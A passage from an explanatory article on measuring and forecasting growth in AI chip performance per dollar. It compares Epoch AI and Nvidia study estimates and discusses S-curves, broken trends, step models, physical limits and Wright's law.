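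The largest disagreement is about FP16 speed. Epoch AI estimates that it grows by 36% a year and doubles every 2.3 years, against 62% and 1.43 years in the Nvidia study. Most of the gap comes from how tensor cores are counted. Epoch AI puts ordinary FP16 speed and tensor-core speed in separate series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues use the highest FP16 speed a chip can reach with either kind of circuit. They argue that the two kinds compete for space on the chip, so a fall in one can make room for a rise in the other.

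The pooled series includes two jumps. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so for those years the study uses FP32 speed, because the chips emulated 16-bit work on their FP32 circuits. FP16 circuits arrived in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, and together they raised speed about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. The whole series, from the slowest chip to the fastest, contains about 12.6 doublings in 18 years. Without the jumps it would contain 9.3, or one every 1.9 years, which is growth of about 43% a year, much closer to 36%.

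The same thing happens in FP32. From 2020 the pooled series switches to TF32, a format that tensor cores use in place of FP32. The A100 runs eight times as fast in TF32 as in ordinary FP32. But TF32 has only 19 bits, so part of this gain comes from the kind of format change that the study objects to in Huang's law.

Epoch AI doesn't completely separate ordinary FP16 speeds from tensor-core speeds either. Its table lists the H100 at 130 TFLOP/s in ordinary FP16 and 990 on tensor cores, but the B200 at 2,200 in both series. The newest chips in the ordinary series therefore seem to be listed at their tensor-core speeds, which would make the 36% estimate too high for ordinary circuits alone.

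Pooling better describes what AI developers gained, but it is a worse basis for a forecast because it includes the two one-time jumps. A fit that starts after the jumps avoids this problem but covers a shorter period. For the four tensor-core chips above, such a fit gave a doubling time of 1.6 years, or 1.7 with the B300 included.

To handle different number formats, Epoch AI's 2026 series instead multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast with half as many bits gets the same score in both formats. This works when speed exactly doubles each time the number of bits halves, but the speed of the B300, the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 system, more than triples between FP8 and FP4. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it at 4,500 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 14,000 in FP4, for scores of 36,000 and 56,000.

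The GB300's score is probably based on its FP4 speed. Epoch AI says that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, whose 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 come to about 300 on this measure. The GB300's FP4 figure is about 185 times the P100's, and its FP8 figure is about 120 times. Scaling the GB300 down to its FP8 speed and refitting the quarterly data lowers growth from 49% to about 40% a year, which lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 to 2.1 years. The 1.7-year estimate therefore looks too short for FP8 work.

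### Which chips

The Nvidia study leaves out consumer cards and other companies' chips, which affects its estimate of growth in FP32 speed much more than its estimate of growth in FP32 speed per dollar. Speed grew by 51% a year, compared with 28% in the broader Epoch AI data it cites, while speed per dollar grew by 31%, compared with 30%. Data-centre GPUs got faster much more quickly than the broader range, but they also got more expensive, which nearly cancelled out their faster growth in FP32 speed.

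The agreement may be partly luck. FP16 speed per dollar still differs, at 41% and 30%, and the broader data leave out tensor cores. Even so, the choice of chips in the sample is a bigger concern for forecasts of speed per chip than for forecasts of FP32 speed per dollar.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* includes only GPUs that developers used to train models with more than a billion parameters, or that manufacturers designed for machine learning. It uses peak FP32 speed for all of them. The selection is relevant to AI, but developers now do most of their work in other number formats.

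### What counts as a price

Del Sozzo and colleagues use launch prices, but they concede that these are close to theoretical for top data-centre GPUs. Nvidia usually doesn't publish a launch price for them, and large customers negotiate their own deals. This is why a third of the GPUs in their dataset are missing from the per-dollar estimates.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run prospects of AI, estimated in 2017 that the best FP32 speed per dollar was rising tenfold every 10 to 16 years, a doubling time of 3.0 to 4.8 years. As a check, it recovered old pages from Passmark, a website that ranks GPUs by benchmark score per dollar, and found a doubling time of 3.7 years. It used the 95th percentile of the listed GPUs because the very highest scores per dollar seemed likely to be errors. The group says it often got unbelievable results and then looked for the mistake that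 had caused them, and it warns that any remaining errors are probably ones that made the results more believable.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) compared release prices, which manufacturers suggest when a GPU comes out, with active prices, which shops and resellers charge later. The group collected 38,138 active price points for 352 GPUs. It also tracked fused multiply-adds, the multiply-and-add steps that tensor cores perform. The group reported the years needed for a tenfold gain, and the table converts them to doubling times.

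| Quantity per dollar | Release prices | Active prices |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed | 3.8 years | 5.1 years |
| FP16 speed | 2.4 years | 3.0 years |
| FP16 fused multiply-adds | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |

Active prices give slower progress in every row. AI Impacts prefers them because they are closer to what people paid. Part of the FP32 gap arises because the release prices start in 2007 and the active prices in 2011. Starting both in 2011 raises the release-price doubling time from 3.8 to 4.1 years, still well short of the 5.1 years for active prices. Demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed GPU prices up in 2017, but leaving out the years after 2016 hardly changes the FP32 result.

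The format matters even more than the kind of price. The last row covers only five years, and performance per dollar rose about thirteenfold at active prices in that time. AI Impacts estimates that some chips with tensor cores brought an improvement of about half an order of magnitude, so this one new type of circuit could account for nearly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI also objects that the estimate uses only values that set a new record, which left just nine data points.

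Epoch AI's 2026 series also mixes two kinds of price. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sell their chips, so the series uses sale prices, which include the companies' profit margins. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so the series uses what they pay the manufacturers. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap by comparison. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.3.

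The effect on the doubling time is small, though. Refitting the three years of quarterly data with only the five Nvidia product lines that the table lists separately gives growth of 48% a year, compared with 49% for the whole market. The effect would grow if Google and Amazon took a much larger share of the market, because the average would then rise partly from a change in how the series measures price.

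Adjusting for inflation shortens the doubling time modestly. The series grows by 49% a year in 2025 dollars, doubling every 1.7 years, and by 45% a year without the adjustment, doubling every 1.9 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust for inflation, so their doubling time of 2.0 years for FP16 speed per dollar would be about 1.9 if consumer prices had risen by 2.5% a year. Our World in Data explains that adjusting by consumer prices accounts for what else a buyer could have bought with the money, but doesn't track the price of AI hardware itself.

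Some authors report falling prices and others report rising performance, and the percentages aren't interchangeable. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate by Baily and colleagues that the price of a TFLOP/s fell by about 24% a year. When the price falls to 76% of its level a year earlier, a dollar buys 1/0.76, or 1.32, times as much performance, so the doubling time is 2.5 years. Treating 24% as the growth in performance per dollar would wrongly give 3.2 years. The correct growth rate, about 32%, is almost the same as the 31% for FP32 in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

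### Counting models or counting money

A fit describes what buyers get if chips are weighted by spending, and what manufacturers offer if they are weighted equally. The TPU v6e had by far the best score at the end of 2025 but accounted for under 3% of the spending in the series, while the GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79%. Equal weighting would give the TPU the same weight as the GB300.

Weighting by spending also lets trade policy affect the doubling time. Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for export under American restrictions, and it scores only 0.3. In the first quarter of 2025 it accounted for more than a tenth of spending, and without it that quarter's average would have been about 9% higher. By the last quarter it had dropped out of the table. Part of the average's rise during 2025 therefore came from customers no longer buying a poor-value chip rather than from technical progress.

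Weighting by spending is better for forecasting what a given budget will buy, since a planner will pay roughly the average price rather than the best one on the market. Equal weights are more useful for measuring how fast engineers improve chips, provided that minor variants don't outweigh the important chips.

### Time windows and product generations

The choice of dates has the largest effect in Epoch AI's 2026 series. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, a rate that would double it in 12 years. It then roughly doubled within a year. The underlying table gives spending and performance for every quarter, so the series can be rebuilt and fitted over other date ranges. The second and fourth rows below come from such a refit.

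| Window | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| start of 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% | 12 years |
| 2023 and 2024 | 19% | 4.0 years |
| 2023 to 2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 2024 and 2025 | 83% | 1.1 years |
| after mid-2024 | about 100% | about 1 year |

An analyst with the same data and method would have reported a doubling time of four years at the end of 2024 and 1.7 years a year later. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of headline figures, still gave 1.7 years in November 2026, with a note that the gains come in spurts.

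The spurts follow from how companies sell chips. A chip's speed is fixed when it goes on sale, so its performance per dollar can improve only if its price falls. The price of Nvidia's H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raised its performance per dollar by 15%. The GB200's price in the series didn't change, and its performance per dollar rose by about 2% solely because of the inflation adjustment. Most progress therefore has to come from buyers moving to a new generation.

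Spending shifted quickly to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, here the GB200 and GB300. In the third quarter of 2024, before Blackwell went on sale, the H100 and H200 took 71% of spending. Blackwell had 20% a quarter later and 79% by the end of 2025. The average score rose from 1.0 to 2.3 as the new chips replaced the old. Once nearly all the money goes to the new generation, the switch can add little more to the average, which rose by only about 2% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

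Google's TPUs show a similar step. Their manufacturing partner, Broadcom, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI, while the total computing power shipped doubled. Computing power per chip therefore rose by about 21% in three months, mostly because more powerful models made up a larger share of shipments.

Progress has stalled before. Using release prices, AI Impacts found that the lowest price per unit of FP32 speed did not improve between 2017 and early 2020, and found a similar pause between early 2009 and 2011. An analyst with data from only one of these periods might have concluded that progress had ended.

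Steps also make the published interval too narrow. The quarterly values lie above the fitted line in the first two quarters, below it in the next six and above it in the last four. Independent errors would rarely fall into such long runs. The ordinary formula assumes independent errors and gives an interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years for these data. Epoch AI's published interval is the same, so it probably makes no allowance for the runs. A common rough correction for such runs about doubles the standard error of the slope. Even a wider interval would describe only the average rate in these three years, which include one complete change of generation.

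A long window reduces the influence of any single step and of errors in the data. Suppose performance doubles every 2.5 years, but the last value is too high by a factor of two. Over five years, the analyst counts three doublings instead of two and estimates a doubling time of 1.7 years. Over twenty years, the same error turns eight doublings into nine, and the estimate is 2.2 years. However, a long window may include older chips that have little in common with new ones, as Epoch AI concluded about chips from before 2006.

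It also helps to measure from the same point in the product cycle at both ends. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, and Epoch AI puts its performance per dollar at about 37 times the P100's. The two chips came out about nine years and several generations apart, so performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years on average. Using the GB300's FP8 speed instead gives a doubling time of 2.0 years. Both figures still include the gain from the introduction of tensor cores.

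## Growth curves whose doubling time changes

Performance per dollar in Epoch AI's sales data grew by 6% a year until mid-2024 and then doubled in about a year. A forecaster who doubts that one doubling time can describe such a series can fit a curve on which the doubling time changes. At any moment on a smooth curve, it is

T(t) = ln 2 / (slope of ln P at time t)

so the doubling time shrinks where the curve steepens on a logarithmic chart and lengthens where it flattens. An exponential needs two parameters, a level and a rate. The alternatives below all need at least one more.

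| Curve | Formula | Extra parameters | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power function | ln P = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(a + βt)) | λ, the shape | shrinks by the same amount every year if λ is negative |
| Double exponential | ln P = c + e^(η + θt) | θ, the acceleration | shrinks by the same percentage every year |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | P = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0))) | L, the ceiling | starts at ln 2 / k and lengthens without limit |
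| Broken line | ln P = a + βt, plus γ(t − τ) after date τ | τ and γ, the date and size of the break | jumps from ln 2 / β to ln 2 / (β + γ) |
| Power of time | ln P = c + b × t^q | q, the exponent | lengthens gradually if q is between 0 and 1 |
| Steps | ln P = ln P0 + the sum of all steps so far | the size and date of each step | exists only as an average over several steps |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data more closely, so a close fit is weak evidence for the extra parameter. Evidence from outside the series, such as a known physical cause that implies the same value, is much stronger.

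### Growth that speeds up

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) makes the best statistical case for acceleration. It uses six long series on data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each measured both with and without accounting for cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century, and the computing data run from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The series include only values that set a new record.

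Nagy and colleagues fitted the power function in the table, which becomes an exponential when λ is zero. They allowed for errors that persist from one year to the next. In all six series, λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount, so they rejected a constant growth rate.

With a negative λ, the doubling time falls linearly. If λ were −0.05, for example, a doubling time of two years would shrink by 0.035 years every year and reach zero after 58 years, when performance would become infinite. Nagy and colleagues point out that this is physically impossible, so growth of this kind has to break down before that date. Their estimates of the date are also too uncertain to be useful.

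They then fitted a broken line and a double exponential to the same data. The broken line did slightly better than the power function in five of the six series after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the differences were too small to rank the curves. This matters more to a forecaster than the rejection of the exponential, because the curves lie close together over the past century and diverge widely after it. On the broken line, the growth rate rose once, decades ago in some series, and has been constant since, whereas on the power function it is still rising. The data can therefore show that growth was faster in 2000 than in 1900, but not that it will be faster in 2035 than today.

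Nagy and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the power function. If each innovation must wait for the last of many requirements to be met, the timing of innovations follows one of a few standard probability distributions. The power function can be derived from that result and some assumptions about cost. The derivation allows λ to be positive, zero or negative, so it supports using this family of curves but gives no reason to expect acceleration.

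*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 LessWrong post, uses the same idea to make a forecast. It adds a recent graphics card, AMD's RX 7600 (21.4 TFLOP/s in FP32 for $270), to Kurzweil's chart of computing speed per dollar since 1900. The post fits a double exponential by eye and gets a current doubling time of 0.93 years. It projects a gain of roughly 1,000 times between 2023 and 2030, compared with about 10 times for an ordinary exponential. The post argues that estimated doubling times of two to three years cover only the GPU era, and that each computing technology levels off before a new one replaces it.

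The forecast of a 1,000-fold increase is much higher than the post's doubling time implies. Seven years at 0.93 years per doubling gives a factor of about 185. To reach 1,000, the growth rate would have to rise by about 8% every year, which would shorten the doubling time to 0.54 years by 2030. Extending the same 8% change back to 1900 gives a doubling time of about 12,000 years, which contradicts the chart's steady progress since then. The author says the figure is a rough estimate from looking at the plot, and would not go below a factor of 100.

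Several readers objected. One asked for a theoretical reason to use a double exponential and listed physical limits on transistors. The author replied that the forecast concerns price, which can fall through cheaper manufacturing even if chips stop getting faster. That is a fair answer, but there are limits to how far prices can fall. Another reader cited a report that Nvidia's profit on its top chips was 80–90% of the sale price. Selling at cost would multiply performance per dollar by 5 to 10, but only once. AMD, which makes the card on the chart, had an operating profit of $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue in 2023, so it had little room to cut prices.

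The most damaging objection came from a former chip designer, who used a public list of the cheapest computing available in each year. Starting in 1997, successive hundredfold gains took six, nine and eleven years, the last ending with the RX 7600, so the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 to 1.4 to 1.7 years. The list is short and depends on a few record-setting machines, but it measures nearly the same thing as the post. Someone else asked what would happen if the author fitted the curve to older data and tested it on later years, but the author did not respond with a test.

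Sales since 2023 fit the slower forecast better. A thousandfold gain in seven years requires growth of 168% a year, and a tenfold gain requires 39%. Epoch AI's series for AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. That series adjusts for number format and covers data-centre chips, so it doesn't directly continue a chart that ends with a consumer card in FP32. Growth sped up after mid-2024, coming closer to the post's 0.93-year doubling time, but had nearly stopped by the end of 2025. A thousandfold gain by 2030 would now require more than tripling every year.

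Acceleration would deserve more weight if a forecaster could identify its cause in advance, such as a new kind of chip with known costs and a delivery date. Readers of the post suggested optical computing and spintronics (which stores information in the spin of electrons), but nobody had costs or delivery dates for either.

### Growth towards a ceiling

An S-shaped curve starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why such curves fit the past well and forecast badly. The logistic curve, the most common kind, follows

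growth per year = k × P × (1 − P/L)

where k is the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. When P is far below L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the ceiling has no visible effect. At 1% of the ceiling the doubling time is only 1% longer than at the start, and at 10% it is 11% longer. It has doubled by the halfway point and is ten times as long at 90%.

Suppose performance has been doubling every two years and stands at 1 today. The table compares growth under a ceiling of 100, a ceiling of 1,000 and no ceiling.

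| | Today | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100 | 0.99 | 24 | 91 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 1.00 | 31 | 506 |
| No ceiling | 1.00 | 32 | 1,024 |

The curves differ by at most 1% today and by less in earlier years. Real chips scatter far more, and the four Nvidia tensor-core chips that gave a doubling time of 1.6 years typically lie about 18% from their fitted line. With that much scatter, reducing the standard error of the average to 1% would take more than 300 independent chips, and a slight change in the fitted line's slope could still account for most of the difference between the curves. Yet the two ceilings lead to forecasts for twenty years ahead that differ by more than a factor of five.

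More precise measurements wouldn't necessarily help. Three exact points determine a logistic curve, but only because the analyst has assumed that growth slows in the logistic way. Sandberg and colleagues give an example of a curve that stays perfectly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from before that point contain no information about the ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to them would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, with what they call "spurious certainty".

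They also ran a simulation in which the true curve had a ceiling of 1. They took five measurements before the halfway point, with random errors about as large as the third value and larger than the first two. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. They conclude that knowing the growth rate helps, but warn that a single estimate is far less certain than these averages. The result is probably even weaker than it looks, because the calculation assumed from the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The midpoint of that range is 1, so the assumption alone would give the right answer without any data.

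Fits to early data tend to put the bend too early and the ceiling too low. They usually place the bend close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow abruptly. Forecasts of peak oil had this problem for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising.

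Data from later in a logistic curve determine its ceiling, but by then the estimate is less useful, because only one doubling remains at the halfway point. A planner would have wanted to know the ceiling five or ten doublings earlier, when it has to be estimated from something other than the growth data. The ceiling in *GATE* could be wrong, but it comes mainly from physics and energy prices, so it doesn't depend on scatter in last year's chip data.

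Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, fitted S-curves to actual hardware. They counted transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using chips from Fairchild and then Intel. This removes the effect of larger chips, whose area doubled every 8.3 years. They compared three descriptions of the data:

- A broken exponential has doubling times of 17 months until the early 1970s and 33 months afterwards.
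- A sum of two S-curves has midpoints in 1979 and 2008, and the second levels off at 10 million transistors per square millimetre.
- A sum of six S-curves has waves in which density typically rose tenfold in about six years and then hardly grew for at least three.

The six-wave model scored best, even after a penalty for extra parameters, and the broken exponential scored worst. Growth does seem to have been uneven, since all the data since 1999 lie above the exponential line, which random errors would be unlikely to produce. Burg and Ausubel link the waves to inventions, such as the planar transistor of 1959 and the silicon gate that Intel used in its first microprocessors. But they matched inventions to waves after finding the waves, and the six-wave model has eighteen parameters for at most 55 annual values.

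At least one chip has already exceeded the ceiling, so it can't be a general limit. The published interval for the ceiling is 9.1 to 10.7 million transistors per square millimetre. Burg and Ausubel mention a chip by the startup Cerebras that has 1.2 trillion transistors and takes up most of a silicon wafer. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across, with an area of about 71,000 square millimetres, so the chip must have at least 17 million transistors per square millimetre. The ceiling was fitted to Intel chips and applied only to the latest wave of growth. Burg and Ausubel expected another wave soon, which is a sensible reading of the history, but it means that the ceiling can't be used to estimate how high density will eventually go. To estimate that final limit, they fitted a further S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves and concluded that density may saturate after one or two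 more. They call this step speculative, and six estimated points are very few for fitting such a curve.

A forecaster with no information about the ceiling still has to decide how long to trust the current trend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests a default. A trend that nobody understands will, as a median guess, last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If it has held for A years, the chance that it lasts at least another s years is

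A / (A + s)

Under this rule, a trend that has held for 20 years has a one in three chance of ending within the next ten. The rule is a useful reminder that a bend needn't come soon. Its weakness is that the result depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Someone who dates the trend in computing from 1900 would put the chance of a break within ten years at about 7%. The rule also assumes that the forecaster observes the trend at a random moment in its life, which is doubtful if people start asking about a trend when it shows signs of ending.

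### Trends that break

In a broken-line model, growth continues at a new constant rate after some date, with no assumed ceiling. Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the clearest hardware case. In 2010 Koomey and colleagues reported that computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. In 2016 he and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found a doubling time of about 2.6 years after 2000.

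Koomey describes the difference as a 100-fold gain per decade against a 16-fold gain, based on doubling every 1.5 and 2.5 years. The more exact doubling times give gains of 83-fold and 14-fold, so a forecast of 2010 efficiency made in 2000 at the old rate would have been too high by a factor of almost six. The break was hard to see at first because a few slower years hardly affect a fit over so wide a range. The 2010 estimate already included years after 2000, and the straight line still explained over 98% of the variation.

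This break has a physical explanation that doesn't depend on Koomey's data. For decades, each smaller generation of transistors used proportionally less power, so the power per square millimetre stayed constant (Dennard scaling). This ended around 2005, at about the time clock speeds stalled. The new rate therefore had a lasting cause and was unlikely to reflect only a few bad years. But it was an average, and some products improved faster. For example, AMD reported that its mobile processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years, which is faster than the original law.

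Breaks are common in other hardware series too. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, collected several to correct the impression that everything in computing grows exponentially. The capacity of a chip of DRAM, the usual kind of main memory, doubled every 1.5 years for two decades, then every 2 years from 1998, and only once in the 4 years from 2006 to 2010. The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. Computations per dollar, however, were still growing exponentially when they wrote.

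Their disk data show how hard it can be to recognise a break when it happens. The cost of storage had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand damaged disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed fairly flat. An analyst in 2014 could have put a break in the trend at 2011, or treated the floods as a temporary shock and expected prices to return to the old line. Three years of prices weren't enough to decide between these readings, but evidence from outside the series could help, such as whether the factories had reopened and whether engineers still had a way to make disks denser. The failure of Kryder's law suggests that the question about density was the harder one to answer.

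A computer can always find the date at which a break in the growth rate most improves the fit. In Epoch AI's twelve quarterly values, that date would be close to mid-2024, shortly before buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A break found this way mostly reflects the product cycle, yet projecting the later rate of about one doubling a year for ten years would give a thousandfold gain.

The doubling time can also lengthen gradually. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, studied scores on the SPEC integer benchmark, a standard set of programs for testing computer processors. The set has changed several times since 1995, so they converted the scores to a common scale using machines tested on both the old and the new version. Their fitted trend is

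ln(score) = 2.69 × t^0.25 − 9.14

with t in months since August 1995. Successive doublings take longer and longer. The one that ended in October 1996 took 6 months, the one that ended in October 2020 took 66, and the curve puts the next one in April 2027, after 78 months.

Ignoring this slowdown greatly raises the forecast. The scores doubled ten times between April 1996 and October 2020, or once every 2.45 years on average. Extending that average for another ten years gives a 17-fold gain, whereas the fitted curve gives 2.7-fold. Using a recent rate removes most of this difference, since keeping the latest doubling time of 66 months gives a 3.5-fold gain.

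Clock speeds provide outside evidence that the slowdown is real. The average clock speed of the tested machines rose from 319 MHz in the 1995 version of the benchmark to 2,220 MHz in the 2000 version, but had reached only 2,571 MHz in the 2017 version. Additional processor cores made up for only part of this slower growth. The exact shape of the curve has much less support, because it depends on counting time from August 1995, when the records begin, and this date has no technical meaning. Just after that date, the formula gives a doubling time of a month and a half. A different starting date would give a different exponent and a somewhat different forecast.

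Wang and colleagues forecast a score of about 29 for a high-end computer at the start of 2028, with a 95% interval from 24.5 to 36.2. The interval is probably too narrow because it accounts for scatter around the curve but not for uncertainty about the curve's form. The forecast covers ordinary processors running general programs, not GPUs, whose speeds have grown much faster.

### Steps and waits

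Fitting a smooth curve to hardware that improves in jumps hides the timing of the jumps. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, proposed a model called Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat for a while and then rises by a step. In a simple version of such a model, the long-run doubling time is

T = ln 2 × (average wait) / (average step in ln P)

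For example, 16-bit tensor-core speed across Nvidia's V100, A100, H100 and B200 rose by factors of 2.6, 3.2 and 2.2, after waits of 2.9, 2.3 and 1.5 years. The average step is a factor of 2.6 and the average wait is 2.25 years, which gives a doubling time of 1.6 years, the same as the straight-line fit. Over a two-year forecast, however, the straight line gives a gain of 2.4 times, while the step model gives no gain, 2.6 times or 7 times, depending on whether Nvidia releases zero, one or two new generations. Over ten years the two methods nearly agree again, because the forecast covers four or five steps.

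Sood and colleagues compared their model with eight others on 25 technologies in six markets, with an average of 32 years of data per technology. The others included exponential curves for Moore's and Kryder's laws, S-curves such as the logistic, Bass and Gompertz models, and other models with steps. The Bass model comes from research on how new products spread among buyers, and the Gompertz curve slows down earlier than the logistic. Neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law held across markets, or even for all the technologies in one market. This test is much broader than a single chart of transistors, but it is better evidence about technology in general than about processors.

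Step size and waiting time also varied with things a forecaster can observe beforehand. Steps were smaller and waits longer when there were more competitors, while technologies with many previous steps tended to have smaller steps and shorter waits. Sood and colleagues also found that recent technologies improved faster than old ones and that technologies in the same market behaved alike. A forecaster can therefore use data from similar technologies when one series has only a few steps.

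The parameters of a step model are very uncertain when estimated only from a few past steps. Three steps between four Nvidia chips can't show whether the waits between steps are getting shorter or whether the 1.5-year wait was an exception. The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a step. The B300 of 2025 is only 14% faster than the B200 in dense 16-bit work, and counting it would reduce the average step size and shorten the average wait. For forecasts of a year or two, a maker's announced specifications and release dates are better evidence than any average of past steps, as long as the forecaster allows for delays.

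### Limits from physics

Physics can supply a ceiling for a growth curve that a fit to early data could not. One commonly cited limit, Landauer's principle, sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit of information at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The reader who raised physical limits in response to the LessWrong post argued that a practical computer would need more than 100 kT per bit, or more than 144 times the minimum, to keep errors from heat under control.

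A disagreement of this size matters less than it might seem. If efficiency has a doubling time T and can still improve by a factor F before the limit, the trend reaches the limit after

T × log2(F)

years. A factor of 144 is about 7.2 doublings, so at Koomey's later rate of 2.6 years, choosing the higher energy brings the date forward by about 19 years. The growth rate matters as well. With room for a thousandfold improvement, the limit is 16 years away at the old rate of 1.57 years per doubling and 26 years away at the new one. So even a perfectly known limit gives only a rough date, and efficiency may start to level off well before it. Computers could also avoid the limit in principle by not erasing information, which is called reversible computing, but they would need more operations or more space for the same task.

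Transistors also have a minimum size, since they can't be smaller than atoms. Epoch AI used transistor limits in a 2022 forecast of GPU performance. In the discussion of *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, the former chip designer took the forecast to imply that silicon performance would flatten in the 2030s, and disagreed. The designer thought that shrinking transistors could become very difficult, and that moving to a different basic technology would slow growth for a while but not stop it.

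GPUs released since then show where a forecast from transistor limits can go wrong, although they can't show what will happen in the 2030s. The B200 is 2.2 times as fast as the H100 in dense 16-bit work, so speed per GPU shows no sign of a ceiling. But each of the B200's two pieces of silicon is only 11% faster than an H100, so most of the gain at this number format came from using more silicon. A forecaster may be able to work out from physics how small a transistor can get, but the number of transistors in a GPU also depends on how much silicon, power and cooling customers will pay for.

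## Wright's law and other models driven by production

The growth curves so far have time as their only input. In models driven by production, the input is how much manufacturers have made, so the forecast changes when sales speed up or slow down. The best-known is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who found in a 1936 study of aircraft that the cost of each unit fell by a fixed percentage every time total production doubled. Engineers also call this relation an experience curve or learning curve. The formula is

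cost = A × Q^(−w)

where Q is cumulative production (everything made so far), A is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so the percentage saved per doubling, or learning rate, is

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−w)

*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the same conversion for fusion magnets and lasers. A w of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, and a w of 1 gives 50%. Early studies suggested that 20% was typical, but in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues suspect that those studies covered an unrepresentative set of products.

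If the cost is the price of a unit of computing performance, Wright's law implies that performance per dollar rises in proportion to Q^w.

### Sahal's equivalence

In 1979 Sahal pointed out that Wright's law looks exactly like Moore's law when production grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows at a continuous rate g:

Q(t) = Q0 × e^(g × t)

Substituting this into Wright's law gives

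cost(t) = A × Q0^(−w) × e^(−w × g × t)

Everything before the last factor is constant, so cost falls exponentially at the rate w × g. The time it takes to halve is

halving time = ln 2 / (w × g) = (doubling time of Q) / w

With a learning rate of 20%, cost halves after about 3.1 doublings of cumulative production. If cumulative production doubles every year, cost halves in about 3.1 years. If it grows by 25% a year, each doubling takes about 3.1 years and cost halves in about 9.6 years. In both cases, a forecaster can't tell from the cost data alone whether time or production caused the decline.

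The two laws give different forecasts only when production growth changes. The table shows the gain in performance per dollar over ten years for a product whose output has doubled every year until now, with a learning rate of 20%. It also includes Goddard's law, which replaces cumulative production with annual production and so attributes falling costs to economies of scale.

| Annual production from now on | Constant doubling time | Wright's law | Goddard's law |
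|---|---|---|---|
| keeps doubling every year | 9.3 times | 9.3 times | 9.3 times |
| grows by 25% a year | 9.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |
| stays at its current level | 9.3 times | 1.8 times | no gain |

Forecasts based on Wright's law respond gradually when production growth slows. After years of annual doubling, cumulative production equals only two years of output at the current rate. If output growth then drops to 25% a year, cumulative production still grows by 63% in the first year and 48% in the second, and its growth rate approaches 25% only later.

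### The hindcast on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested which law would have given the best forecasts. They collected inflation-adjusted unit costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies, computer hardware and beer. Each series covered between 10 and 39 years. They compared six laws, each of which relates the logarithm of cost to different inputs:

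| Law | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Moore | time |
| Wright | cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | annual production and earlier cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production |

"Moore's law" here means that cost falls exponentially at whatever rate fits the product, which for beer is much slower than for transistors.

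For each technology, Nagy and colleagues went back to a past year, fitted each law to the earlier data, and forecast the cost in every later year. Their hindcast produced 37,745 errors. They found that the square root of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, rose roughly in a straight line with the number of years ahead:

√|log10(actual cost / forecast cost)| ≈ a + b × years ahead

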